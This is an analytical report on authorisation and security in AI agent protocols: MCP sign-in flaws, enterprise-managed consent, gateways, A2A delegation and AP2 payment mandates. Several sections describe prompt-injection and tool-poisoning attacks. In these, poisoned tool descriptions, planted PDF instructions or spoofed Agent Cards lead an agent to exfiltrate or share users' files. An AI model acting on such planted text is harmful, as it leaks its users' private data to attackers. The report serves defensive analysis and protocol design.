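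The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires a server in this position to keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and to check it before sending her on to the outside service. The server's own consent page must show the client's name, the scopes requested at the outside service and the return address. Only the small company can apply this rule, because the drive provider receives every request under the same client ID. The user can still approve the wrong client, since an attacker may register his under a familiar name. The guidance lists dynamic registration among the conditions for the attack, so phasing it out should help, although an attacker can also publish a metadata document.

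A cruder fault is token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. MCP bans this. The token could be misused, and the outside service's logs may show the wrong program as the source of the call, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

Zhou and colleagues measured some related faults. They connected VS Code's Copilot to their 119 test servers, recorded the sign-in traffic, and sent altered requests to see which ones the servers accepted. They checked every alert by hand and confirmed 325 of 379. Of the 81 servers that passed users on to another service, 18 (22%) mishandled the second sign-in. Twelve required PKCE from the client but didn't use it with the outside service. Seven stored the return address unprotected in the second sign-in request and accepted it after it was altered. One of these managed customers' databases, and the fault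 could have let an attacker take over an account, though Zhou and colleagues didn't take over any real one. They didn't measure the cookie problem directly, so the 22% doesn't show how many servers are vulnerable to it.

### A server that can't tell its callers apart

Suppose the firm runs its own drive server on the office network. An administrator signs in to the drive once, and the server stores the credential and uses it for every call. An assistant in the finance department can read the files, as intended, but so can an intern's script or a visitor's laptop that can reach the server. They all act with the administrator's rights. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. The drive provider can't detect it, because the credential is genuine.

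The sample consisted of 6,137 open-source servers from two research collections, MCPCollection and MCPZoo. About 61% used JavaScript or TypeScript, and the rest used Python. More than two-thirds came from three online marketplaces, and 5,246 had 50 or fewer GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The sample therefore represents what developers publish better than what people use.

The team built a program, MCPAuthChecker, to examine the servers' code. For each tool, it traced the path from the point where a call starts to run to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting another service. It searched that path for an authorisation check that applied to that specific call. If the code contained a check but its effect was unclear, the program started the server on the team's own computer and made the call to see whether it succeeded.

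The result was that 2,846 servers (46.4%) failed. The paper sorts the failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Runs its tools for any caller | 1,279 |
| Cached check | Checks once, such as at start-up, and reuses the result | 242 |
| Incomplete check | Checks while running, but relies on stored state or covers only some calls | 1,639 |

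The rows add up to more than 2,846 because some servers failed in more than one way. More oddly, the paper's breakdown covers only 5,400 servers. If the team never classified the other 737, the failure rate is closer to 53%.

However, the servers in the first row let everyone in, rather than confusing one caller with another. Excluding them, between 1,567 and 1,881 of the 5,400 servers (at most 35%) relied on an old or partial authorisation. The abstract's claim that "most" servers rely on persistent authorisation is therefore too strong. MCPAuthChecker also recognised only 90% to 92% of authorisation checks in a validation sample, so it probably failed some servers because it missed their checks.

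A failure doesn't mean that an attacker could get in. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can already send calls to a server that a legitimate user has authorised. They don't account for local servers that only one client can reach, and they didn't test any live deployments. Still, popular servers did no better than obscure ones. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars, 43 failed.

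The team also looked at 87 widely used MCP projects, each with over 1,000 stars, and found that eight had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. The developers of two projects replied that other people had already reported similar faults, which were listed in the public vulnerability catalogue. A third project fixed the fault in its latest release. The other five were still in private disclosure. A maintainer of one of these five tested a fix with the team and credited the team in the release notes. For the larger set of 2,846, the team began reporting in stages because it couldn't notify everyone at once, so many of those developers may not have heard yet.

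MCP's security guidance addresses this by saying that servers which implement authorisation MUST verify every request, but each server's developer has to apply the rule. The protocol also dropped sessions in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to remember a job between calls now gives the client a handle, such as a shopping cart number, to send back with the next call. Servers MUST NOT accept a handle as proof of identity, and SHOULD tie it to the user named in the verified token. Huang and colleagues' proposed fix ties each authorisation to a session opened at connection, so it would need adapting to the new design.

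A server that uses the administrator's credential for everyone must verify each caller's token and also work out what that caller may do on the drive. It can't rely on the client's name, which accompanies every request, because a program can send any name. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so this rule doesn't apply to a server without it.

### A misleading tool description

A tool's description, which the model reads when choosing tools, can also contain instructions. Suppose the user adds a free calculator whose description includes an instruction to put the contents of certain drive files in calls to the calculator. If the model follows it, the model reads those files with her valid token and passes them to the calculator's server as ordinary input. The calculator's owner gets the files without having access to the drive, an attack researchers call tool poisoning.

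*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven clients against four types of tool poisoning. Six ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the seventh was Google's Gemini CLI. Five had no fixed check on tool descriptions before the model read them. The approval prompts in Claude Desktop and the coding tool Cline showed every input to a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long inputs and could approve a call without noticing the stolen text at the end.

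The paper concludes that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Its test shows that clients matter, but can't establish that they matter more than models, because the model hardly varied. MCPTox, an older benchmark that the paper summarises, suggests that models matter too. It tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases built from the tools of 45 live servers. The attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and every agent refused fewer than 3% of them. Those models are old, and current ones may well do better.

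MCP doesn't require clients to check tool descriptions. Its binding rule about distrusting annotations covers a tool's labels, which are only part of what the model reads. Its recommendation to show users a tool's inputs before sending them is more useful, because a user who saw that a contract was about to be sent to a calculator would probably question it. This protection works only if the client's developer implements it and the prompt shows the whole input.

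A client can scan tool descriptions for suspicious instructions, but it can't simply withhold the descriptions, because the model needs them to use the tools. A description can also change after the user has approved the server. Shen and colleagues list this separately as a "rug pull", and note that MCP doesn't require cryptographic proof that a server's content hasn't changed since someone checked it.

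### Harmless tools in a dangerous combination

A session can leak data even if every server in it is honest. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a March post from the MCP project, uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make this possible. The agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out.

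The tidying agent meets all three. It can read the firm's contracts, and one of the files may be a supplier's PDF containing instructions for an AI agent. If the user has granted files:share, a planted instruction can lead the agent to share a contract with an outsider. The drive server would accept the call because the token is valid and has the right scope.

Shen and colleagues describe a similar incident in early 2025, in which attackers put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of the files, the text led the assistant to use a second tool, which sent out data from private repositories. A sandbox didn't help, because the assistant was allowed to use both tools.

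Hungerford and colleagues argue that the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". A server's developer can't foresee which other tools the user will connect, so the client, which has the full list, must apply any safeguard. But no binding MCP rule requires the client to check for the risky combination of tools. The nearest provisions are the recommendation to keep a person in the loop and the openWorldHint label.

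The March post quotes a suggestion that once a session has taken in untrusted content, the client should block any action that could send data out, or ask the user first. This would catch the supplier's PDF only if the client knew where the file came from. A label on read_file can't show this, because the tool also opens colleagues' files, but a label on the tool's response could. The project's interest group lists response labels among its open questions. Even with perfect labels, some jobs need all three conditions. An agent that answers customers' emails from company records has to read private data, accept messages from strangers and reply to them. The client would have to ask someone to approve nearly every reply, or accept some risk.

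### Where the fault lies

Huang, Dai and colleagues blame caller identity confusion on developers rather than on the specification, which permits servers to reuse an authorisation but leaves them to decide whom it covers. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to haste. MCP went from no mandatory authentication to a fairly complete OAuth framework in about a year, and many developers seem to have built just enough to make connections work.

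Some faults are ordinary bugs. In 2025, mcp-remote, a widely used client package, had a flaw that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by supplying a crafted sign-in address. MCP's guidance now requires clients to reject dangerous types of address and forbids them to open addresses through a command shell. Developers can fix such bugs without making language models more reliable.

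But when so many developers make the same mistakes, it's hard to blame only the developers. MCP made authorisation optional and, for a time, recommended open registration, so a server could follow the specification and still leave its users exposed. MCP's *Security Policy* acknowledges that many vulnerabilities come from shared patterns or from behaviour in the specification that several official libraries implement the same way. It accepts reports of token leaks and of access from one customer's account to another's as vulnerabilities if the specification or an official library causes them.

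The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls for changes ranging from the protocol's design to the monitoring of running systems to address unchecked trust between agents and the leakage of context from one task to another. It warns against treating these as isolated problems to patch at the interface. That seems right for problems that cross several programs, but it's too broad for a server that fails to check a return address. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) more usefully distinguishes traditional threats that AI amplifies from new ones. The traditional threats mostly have known remedies.

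The weakness in language models is harder to fix. Shen and colleagues object that MCP doesn't enforce the boundary between instructions and data, but it isn't clear that any protocol could. Even if MCP marked the supplier's PDF as data and the client passed that mark to the model, the model would still read the planted instruction and might follow it. Hungerford and colleagues accept that models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, with or without MCP.

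Even a perfectly reliable model wouldn't stop a server from sending an authorization code to the wrong client or using an administrator's credential for a stranger. Server developers have to fix those problems, and stricter rules in MCP would help. Poisoned tool descriptions and planted instructions, by contrast, work mainly because models act on text they should ignore. MCP adds to the danger by giving the model text from strangers and making it easy to connect many tools at once.

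### Guarantees outside the model

The March post's advice to rely on authorisation, network controls and sandboxes for firm guarantees, rather than on labels, applies here too.

If the token for the shared drive lacks files:share, the server will refuse a sharing call, even if a planted instruction has persuaded the model to make one. A network rule that lets the agent contact only the drive provider would stop it from sending a contract to the calculator's website. A sandbox could keep a local server from reading the tax returns on the user's laptop. None of these depends on the model's judgement, so they are much better protection than a warning in the prompt.

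These safeguards work by removing abilities that some users need. Once the user grants files:share so that the agent can send a folder to her accountant, the same token also lets the agent follow the instruction in the supplier's PDF. The network rule doesn't help there, because requests to share with the accountant and with a thief both go to the drive provider. For those calls, the remaining safeguards are a narrower rule at the drive, such as a list of permitted recipients, or a person who checks the recipient's name.

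Someone also has to set up these controls. The project's security policy warns that the stdio connection in its official libraries "is not a sandbox", and makes whoever runs a local server with reduced privileges responsible for isolating it. *Systematization of Knowledge* notes that many vendors leave such hardening to the companies that install their products, or to end users, and that human approval is often the only defence. A firm's IT department can restrict tokens and network access for every agent in the office, but someone who installs a free calculator on her own laptop probably won't set up these restrictions.

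## How employers take over the consent decision

A company's IT department can also make the consent decision itself, so that employees never see a consent page for the shared drive. MCP supports this through an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA). Parecki (2025) proposed it in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* so that employees wouldn't have to connect their assistants to each service by hand, and so that administrators could control which servers people use. Aaron Parecki works on identity standards at Okta, which sells sign-in software to businesses. The MCP project declared the extension stable in June 2026.

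In a firm with 500 people and ten servers, asking each person to consent to each server can require 5,000 separate decisions, and probably nobody has a full list of them. EMA replaces these decisions with one policy.

### One sign-in for every server

EMA relies on the company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to email and other work software. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the exchange, which for the shared drive would go like this:

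1. The employee signs in to her assistant through the identity provider, and the assistant receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. When the assistant needs the drive, it sends this statement back to the identity provider and requests access.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, which can depend on her department, her role and the client she is using. If the policy forbids the connection, the assistant gets an error.
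4. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues a second signed statement, addressed to the drive's authorization server.
5. The assistant exchanges the second statement for an ordinary access token and calls the drive.

Only the first step uses her browser. If the drive later rejects a call because the token is missing, Claude gets one in the background and retries the call, according to Anthropic's instructions for server developers.

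The second statement is called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) explains that an ID-JAG identifies the employee and the client, and can list the scopes that the policy allows. A policy might let engineers read source code from their code editor and let the marketing team edit internal documents. The client can reuse an unexpired ID-JAG to renew its token for the drive, but can't use it with another company's authorization server.

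The drive company can still refuse, because *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) lets the company's authorization server decide whether to accept an ID-JAG and which scopes to grant. The document is still a draft, although the MCP extension built on it is marked stable.

EMA works only if the client and the server already trust the same identity provider for sign-in. It also rules out dynamic registration, because the ID-JAG contains a fixed client ID that the authorization server must recognise. EMA has no effect on a server that requires no authentication, because clients don't need a token to use it.

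### Who sees, grants and revokes access

| | Individual consent | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Each employee, for each server | An administrator, for whole groups or roles |
| What the employee sees | A consent page for each server | The company's sign-in page |
| Who limits the scopes | The employee, if the page lets her | The administrator, and then the server |
| What the employer sees | Often no central record | Which connections the identity provider approved |
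| How access ends | Someone cancels it at each service | An administrator removes it at the identity provider, though existing tokens may keep working |

The last row matters when someone leaves the company. Notion, which makes software for shared documents, warns that an active connection can keep working for up to eight hours after a company revokes access at the identity provider. The claim in Model Context Protocol that revocation takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients" is therefore too strong. If the company dismisses someone at 9 a.m., her agent might still be able to read the company's Notion pages that afternoon, unless an administrator also disconnects her in Notion.

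Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* suggests that administrators shorten the life of access tokens, since Claude can renew them without any action from users. But according to the company's instructions for server developers, the service's authorization server sets that lifetime, so the employer may have to accept the service's choice. Still, removing someone once and waiting a few hours for the tokens to expire is much better than finding her grants in ten services.

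The records are also less complete than the launch announcement's promise of "one auditable trail across every connector" suggests. WorkOS quotes the extension's warning that the identity provider's visibility "does not extend to the actual MCP traffic". If an employee's assistant gets access to a drive and then deletes 3,000 files, the log can record the access but not the deletions.

### Sending every call through a gateway

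A company can record or block individual calls by routing them through a gateway, a server between its clients and its MCP servers. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes one that handles calls to dozens of servers. The paper doesn't name the company, but two of the three authors give PayPal email addresses.

Before the gateway, each team had secured its own server. Some teams used OAuth, some gave every caller the same API key, and some checked nothing because the server was "internal only". Kumar and colleagues blame the MCP specification for leaving every detail to developers. They overlook the detailed procedure MCP now has, but their complaint is partly fair because that procedure is optional.

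An employee now signs in to the gateway once. The gateway keeps her token and gives her client only a session handle, a string that stands for the token. On each call, the gateway looks up the token, checks that she is allowed to use the server, and forwards the call. The system behind the server then controls which records she can see. Someone who stole the handle could presumably act as her through the gateway.

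Some agents act for no particular user. In the paper's example, an Office 365 server offers tools for mail and calendars. When an employee asks her assistant to summarise her unread mail, that call must open only her mailbox. Every night, a program uses the same server to compile a digest of the team's calendar. The program signs in with a service account, which belongs to the program instead of a person. The gateway blocks it from any access that depends on a user's identity, because otherwise a configuration mistake could let it read somebody's mail.

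The only consent for the nightly program is the decision to create its account and give it a role. Nobody sees a consent page, so a role that is too broad may go unnoticed for months.

A person may also need to act through a service account, perhaps because the outside system accepts only one key. The gateway checks that she is allowed to use that account, then attaches the key, which her client never receives, and logs both her name and the account's. This check would have protected the drive server that used one administrator's credential for every caller.

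Kumar and colleagues give no measurements of how well the gateway works. Their best evidence is an anecdote about a security review. The reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month and got the answer with a single query, which wouldn't have been possible with EMA alone.

They found that the hardest part was persuading every team to use the gateway, which controls only the calls that pass through it. A gateway also holds tokens and keys for many systems in one place, so a break-in there would be worse than a break-in at any one server.

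### Approved lists and private registries

EMA and the gateway each need a list of approved servers. With EMA, the identity provider keeps the list, along with the rules for who may use each server. The gateway's catalogue is a private registry, a company's own directory of servers. Once a team registers its server there, employees who have installed the company's single connector can use that server. Lists can also restrict clients. For example, Notion lets a company choose which AI applications may connect to its workspace, and this list still applies under EMA.

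A list at the identity provider can't stop an employee from using a server that never contacts the identity provider. According to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*, employees can still add personal connectors to the ones their company provides. So the free calculator with the poisoned description could reach an employee's assistant even if IT hadn't approved it. To keep it out, the firm would have to restrict the client, the laptop or the network as well.

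A server's owner can also change a tool description after the employer has approved the server, and the new text could then reach every employee whose client connects to it.

### Whether the employer decides better

The employer has a good claim to decide whether agents can access a shared drive. The files belong to the firm, and an employee who gives an agent access to them risks her colleagues' work as well as her own. An administrator can spend an hour comparing scopes, while an employee usually sees the consent page when she is trying to do something else. The firm can also require a connector to use the corporate identity, so nobody links a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

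Posta, Pathan and Kobler go further in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, where they call asking each user to consent "the wrong model". They work for Okta and solo.io, which have a commercial interest in the alternative. No company promoting EMA has published a comparison of the permissions that administrators and employees approve, so the claim that central control prevents hasty approvals is plausible but untested.

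Administrators have a weakness too, because they decide before there is any task and don't know that one employee only wants a summary of a memo. That employee also loses the chance to refuse. WorkOS supports the change but concedes that the consent page is no longer "a place where a user can notice something and decline". Losing that chance matters most when the information is about the employee herself. Granola, one of the first services to support EMA, keeps notes of meetings, and she may not want an assistant to read hers. She could avoid asking about meetings, but the model chooses which tools to call and could read the notes anyway.

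An administrator's mistake can also affect every employee. In its guide for companies testing EMA with Claude, Okta tells administrators to select "Allow all" as the scope condition for each server. That is convenient in a test, but in normal use it would remove the identity provider's limit on scopes for every employee in the group. Some of the 500 employees might have refused files:share if asked individually, but one careless setting could give it to all 500 agents, and a supplier's PDF with planted instructions needs to reach only one of them.

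The employee's own permissions still limit the damage. Notion and Supabase say that Claude gets no more access than the employee already has, so an intern's agent can't open the payroll records unless the intern can. But EMA may give more employees' agents access in the first place. *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server* (Kilic and gregnr, 2026) explains that previously only an organisation's owners could authorise the connection between Claude and Supabase. Now any employee the policy covers can use it within their existing role. Supabase's head of security told Anthropic that the earlier alternative was to give the whole team personal access tokens, which sounds worse.

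If a firm switches on both managed authorisation and ordinary browser sign-in, Claude tries the managed route first and asks the employee to sign in herself if that fails. Anthropic says this fallback keeps people working during a fault at the identity provider, but makes no exception for an employee whom the policy has refused. A firm that wants its policy to be final should turn off browser sign-in.

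EMA doesn't control whether the client requires approval before each call, so a firm can still combine the two kinds of consent. The firm could give everyone files:read, reserve files:share for the few roles that need it, and set its clients to require approval before any deletion.

### Who has adopted it

Nearly all the adoption figures come from companies that sell part of the system. Seven services supported EMA in June 2026: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack joined in August, when Anthropic made the feature generally available. Some of Anthropic's help pages, however, describe it as a beta. These ten services are a tiny share of the 19,388 servers that Stein counted, but many offices use them. Among clients, Claude supports EMA and VS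 Code has a preview.

The clearest user figure is 2,000 employees at the financial software company Ramp. It comes from a Ramp engineer quoted in Anthropic's launch post. Zuplo, which sells gateways, counts "25+ early adopters" of Okta's version of the protocol and is one of them. There doesn't seem to be an independent count of companies or employees.

The small firm with the shared drive may not be able to use EMA. Notion offers it only on its Enterprise plan, and Slack requires its Enterprise+ plan and the cooperation of administrators in Slack, Okta and Claude. Dependence on Okta has been another obstacle. The MCP documentation mentions Microsoft's Azure AD, now called Entra ID, as an example of an identity provider, but Atlassian's *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)* notes that nobody had formally tested it with Atlassian's server.

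In November 2026, Okta began accepting employees and agents whose accounts are with Ping, Descope or Oracle. According to FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026), Okta checks the other provider's token and then issues a short-lived one of its own. A company can therefore keep its staff accounts elsewhere but still needs Okta to use this service.

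## How authority passes between agents and into payments

An employer can limit which services an employee's assistant may use, but that policy doesn't apply to another company's agent when the assistant hands it part of the work. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers that handover. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and a minor update, 1.0.1, followed in May. A2A has detailed rules on how one agent asks another to do something, but few on how much of the user's authority passes with the request.

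### One task, step by step

Suppose a user tells her assistant, "Get me to Lisbon on Friday for under €300." The assistant can't book flights, so it looks for a travel agent, here meaning an AI agent that a travel company runs. Under A2A's specification, the job goes like this:

1. The travel company publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its agent's name, web address, skills and accepted sign-in methods.
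2. The assistant finds the card at a standard location on the company's domain or in a catalogue, or uses an address that someone configured in advance.
3. The assistant obtains a credential by one of the methods on the card, such as OAuth. This happens outside A2A.
4. The assistant sends a message, usually in ordinary language. The travel agent either answers at once or opens a task and returns its ID.
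5. While the travel agent works, the assistant can check the task's status, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address where the travel agent can send them.
6. The travel agent attaches the result, such as an itinerary, and marks the task as completed. A2A calls the result an artifact.

A task can also fail, and the travel agent can reject it or pause it to ask for more information. The assistant can ask to cancel it, but A2A doesn't guarantee cancellation, so the user may be unable to stop the task once her assistant has passed it on.

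Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the assistant can't access the travel agent's tools, memory or plans. This lets companies offer an agent without revealing how it works. But it also means that the user's client, which can ask for her approval before sending the task to the travel agent, can't ask again before the travel agent calls one of its own tools.

### What A2A requires of each agent

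A2A is stricter than MCP about authentication. An agent MUST authenticate every request according to the requirements on its card and MUST check that the caller is allowed to perform the operation. One customer therefore shouldn't be able to read another's tasks just by knowing the task IDs. But each agent sets its own requirements, and a sample server that Ghumare reproduces has authentication switched off, which is fine in a tutorial but not in a product.

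Under A2A, an agent that knows who is calling must still decide what the caller may do. The agent's card can list the scopes that each skill needs, but a request has no field for naming a skill. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, points out that the receiving agent has to infer the operation from the message. If a travel company wants to let some callers search for flights but not book them, its agent has to interpret each message correctly to apply that rule. An MCP server can apply such a rule more easily, because every tool call includes the tool's name.

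Scopes can also be very broad. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for Google's hosted version of A2A, lists the same two accepted scopes for reading an agent's extended card and for deleting a notification setting. One of them, cloud-platform, covers most of Google Cloud, so it hardly limits what the caller can do, though Google's separate account permissions may.

An attacker can use an Agent Card to mislead the assistant. Ghumare describes two such attacks that security researchers have identified. One is to copy a trusted company's card and change only the web address, so that the assistant sends tasks to the attacker. The other is to put instructions for the assistant's model in the card's descriptions, much like a poisoned tool description in MCP.

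A2A cards can carry an optional digital signature, which lets an assistant detect changes. The company puts the card into a standard form before signing it, so that differences in spacing or order don't affect the check. The assistant SHOULD verify a signature before it trusts the card, and the check fails if someone changed the web address after the card was signed. But a card can specify where to find the key for checking its signature, so an attacker can sign a fake card with his own key and point to that key. The assistant must therefore also establish that the key belongs to the company named on the card. It must then decide whether to trust that company with the job, which a valid signature doesn't settle.

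### What the last agent can check

Suppose the travel agent finds a flight and passes the booking to an airline's booking agent. The user's instruction has then gone from her assistant to the travel agent to the booking agent, and two models have rewritten it along the way.

The booking agent can verify that the request came from the travel company, but it can't confirm through A2A that a user asked for a flight or that the €300 limit is correct. A2A carries the limit only as text that the travel agent wrote, so the request still looks valid if the travel agent changes the limit to €3,000 or leaves it out.

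If permissions had to shrink or stay the same at each step, they would satisfy this rule:

*booking agent's permissions ⊆ travel agent's permissions ⊆ assistant's permissions ⊆ user's permissions*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. A2A has no such rule. Each agent authorises its immediate caller under its own policy, and the travel company may have a contract that lets it book any seat on credit. Its agent then has far more authority at the airline than the user has or meant to give for one trip. A misleading request from the assistant could make the travel company's agent another confused deputy, using the company's authority for something the user never wanted.

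A2A lets an agent get a decision from further up the chain. Suppose the only seat left costs €340. The booking agent can pause its task in the `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` state and explain what it needs. The travel agent can pause its own task in the same way and pass the request to the assistant, which can ask the user. She then decides on a particular fare with her original instruction in mind, which is much more useful than a consent page she saw before anyone had looked for flights.

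She may never see the request, however, because A2A lets a client ask another agent or service for the authorisation instead of a person. If she does see it, she reads her assistant's summary of what the travel agent said about the problem, and either agent may have left out the word "non-refundable".

A2A also doesn't define what her "yes" covers. It could mean this fare, any fare up to €340, or any flight that day. Under the working draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, agents are not to treat the pause itself as permission or assume that a credential for one step covers later messages in the same task. But the draft leaves the meaning of the approval to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to A2A.

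If an approval produces a credential, A2A recommends sending it directly to the agent that requested it, because every agent that relayed it could read it. If agents agree to pass credentials along the chain anyway, A2A recommends restricting each one so that only the agent that requested it can use it.

Companies already use A2A despite these gaps. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant on its phones, and agents inside apps. It also lists WeChat among the first major apps to let phone assistants start messages and calls this way, with "dual authorization". The foundation doesn't explain the term, but presumably the user has to authorise both the assistant and WeChat. That would be easier to arrange than authorisation for the Lisbon trip, because both programs are on her phone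 and can ask her directly, while the airline's booking agent can't.

### Proposals for delegation that others can verify

The most established remedy is token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020. The travel agent would send an authorization server the token it received and get back a new one to use at the airline. The new token can identify the user as the person with the authority and the travel agent as the program acting for her. If the assistant acted for her earlier, the token can record that too by nesting one actor inside another.

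The airline could then at least confirm which user the request is for. But the standard doesn't require the new token to have fewer permissions than the old one. It also treats earlier actors in the chain as information only, so the airline mustn't use them to decide on access. The airline also has to trust the server that issued the token, which is easy inside one company but harder when the user, the travel company and the airline don't share a sign-in provider.

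Enterprise-Managed Authorization already uses token exchange when an assistant swaps a statement of the employee's identity for one addressed to the drive. But that exchange gives one assistant access to one service and doesn't pass authority through a chain of agents.

AGNTCY proposes that the token also describe the job. Its sample token names the user, two agents, the A2A task ID, one permitted action (restarting) and the one service to restart. The project also proposes a field for the caller to declare the operation it is requesting. This declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, since otherwise an agent could give itself new ones by declaring them.

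In the Lisbon case, such a token could permit one booking on one flight, which the airline's computer could check without interpreting the user's sentence. AGNTCY accepts that her broader objective would remain background for whoever approves the request, because no server can test a call against free text. The project's software can verify an agent's identity, allow or block tools by name, and hold a call until a person approves it. But it doesn't issue the task token, and the rule that permissions narrow at each step is only planned.

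MCP-I (Model Context Protocol – Identity), developed by Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, uses signed credentials that don't depend on a shared sign-in provider. The user would sign a statement giving her assistant specific permissions, and the assistant would present it to each service. Vouched compares this to a power of attorney that any service can check immediately. The comparison is apt, but like a bank that receives a power of attorney, the airline would still have to check whether it recognises whoever certified the statement and whether the user has since cancelled it.

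Biometric Update's *Vouched donates MCP-I framework to Decentralized Identity Foundation* reports that Vouched gave the framework to the industry group for further development. Vouched calls it a starting point rather than a finished product, so it shouldn't yet count as a deployed solution to the problem.

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) addresses conditions that an OAuth scope can't express. For example, an airline might allow a travel agent to make bookings but forbid it to keep passport details afterwards. Under a US model law on electronic transactions, a contract that an agent accepts can bind the user even if she doesn't know about it.

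In Kadaboina's model, the airline publishes its terms as numbered clauses. The travel agent must record whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. Disputing a clause blocks only the skills that depend on it. Whenever the agent later acts, it records the relevant clause, its decision and its reason. Each record points to an earlier one, so an auditor can trace an action back to the exact version of the terms.

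The idea comes from Kadaboina's experience with terms of service for people. He built a system that recorded which version each user had accepted, and found that the median user spent under four seconds on the page. An agent can at least process every clause each time. But the resulting record does not prove compliance, as the paper claims it does. An agent could write "deleted the passport number" and still keep it, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision.

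Kadaboina used a program to check that the sequence of consent steps has nine desired properties, for example that no skill runs without recorded consent. The check is useful evidence about the design, but it can't show that an agent's records are true. The consent model records the agent's acceptance of the airline's terms, so it wouldn't help the airline verify the user's €300 limit. The model exists as a specification and example code, with no reported deployment.

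### A purchase with signed limits

Payment protocols express the limit in a form a computer can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to Eco, a payments company, version 0.2.0 followed in April 2026. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, where work on the specification continues.

AP2 grants permission through a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate covering the goods, and the companies that provide and process the payment receive a Payment Mandate covering the money. Each mandate can be open, with conditions for a future purchase, or closed, for one final order.

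If the user is present when the order is ready, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she wants the assistant to buy while she is away, she approves open ones. Suppose she wants a ticket to Lisbon for no more than €300, and the offer to her assistant ends on Thursday at 6 p.m. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work like this:

1. The assistant drafts an open Checkout Mandate for the ticket and an open Payment Mandate for up to €300, both expiring on Thursday at 6 p.m. Both include the assistant's public key, so another program can't use them.
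2. A "trusted surface" shows the user the terms, and she approves them. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, because AP2 forbids a language model from running it.
3. On Wednesday the fare falls to €280. The airline sends the assistant an order for that amount, signed with the airline's key.
4. The assistant creates closed mandates for the order and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the airline's order, so they can't be reused for another one.
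5. The company that holds the user's card details checks both Payment Mandates and releases a payment credential for the order.
6. The airline checks the Checkout Mandates, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order. They then return signed receipts.

Alongside the checks on signatures and keys, the purchase has to meet these conditions:

*price ≤ €300 and time < Thursday 6 p.m. and hash in the mandate = hash of the airline's order*

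A €320 fare fails the first condition, and a €280 fare on Friday morning fails the second. AP2 requires ordinary code to make these checks, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. Instructions planted on a travel website might lead the assistant to try to buy a €900 ticket, but the ticket would still fail the check because it costs more than €300.

The payment companies can make their checks without learning what she bought. They receive a hash of the order, and the airline's signature must include a random element, so they can't work out the contents by hashing a list of likely orders.

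### Where the mandate falls short

The assistant drafts the mandate, so the mandate can still misstate what the user wants. If the assistant writes €3,000 instead of €300, the trusted surface will show €3,000, and the user has to notice the error before she signs. If she misses it, her signature will record approval of €3,000.

Some wishes are also hard to express as precise conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets for at most $1,000, close to the main stage. Code can check the price, but "close" needs a definition, such as a list of acceptable rows. Developers can add new types of condition if they supply an exact way to test them. A merchant that is unsure can also require the user to come back and confirm.

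AP2 lets companies accept a mandate signed by a trusted provider of agents instead of with the user's own credential. In that case, the airline relies on the assistant's maker to report her approval honestly. One company can also play several or all of AP2's roles, which leaves fewer independent parties to catch its mistakes.

AP2 also has a gap around repeated purchases. An agent MUST NOT present the same open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, since otherwise it could spend €300 several times. But this rule depends on the compliance of the shopping agent, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. The company that holds the card details can more easily prevent a second purchase, because it receives the Payment Mandate each time and can keep a record.

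AP2 version 0.2 also doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so the user's assistant has no standard way to give the travel agent part of its €300 authority. The travel company could instead act as the merchant and sell the user the ticket. Her mandate would then limit what she pays the travel company, but it wouldn't control what the company's agent does at the airline.

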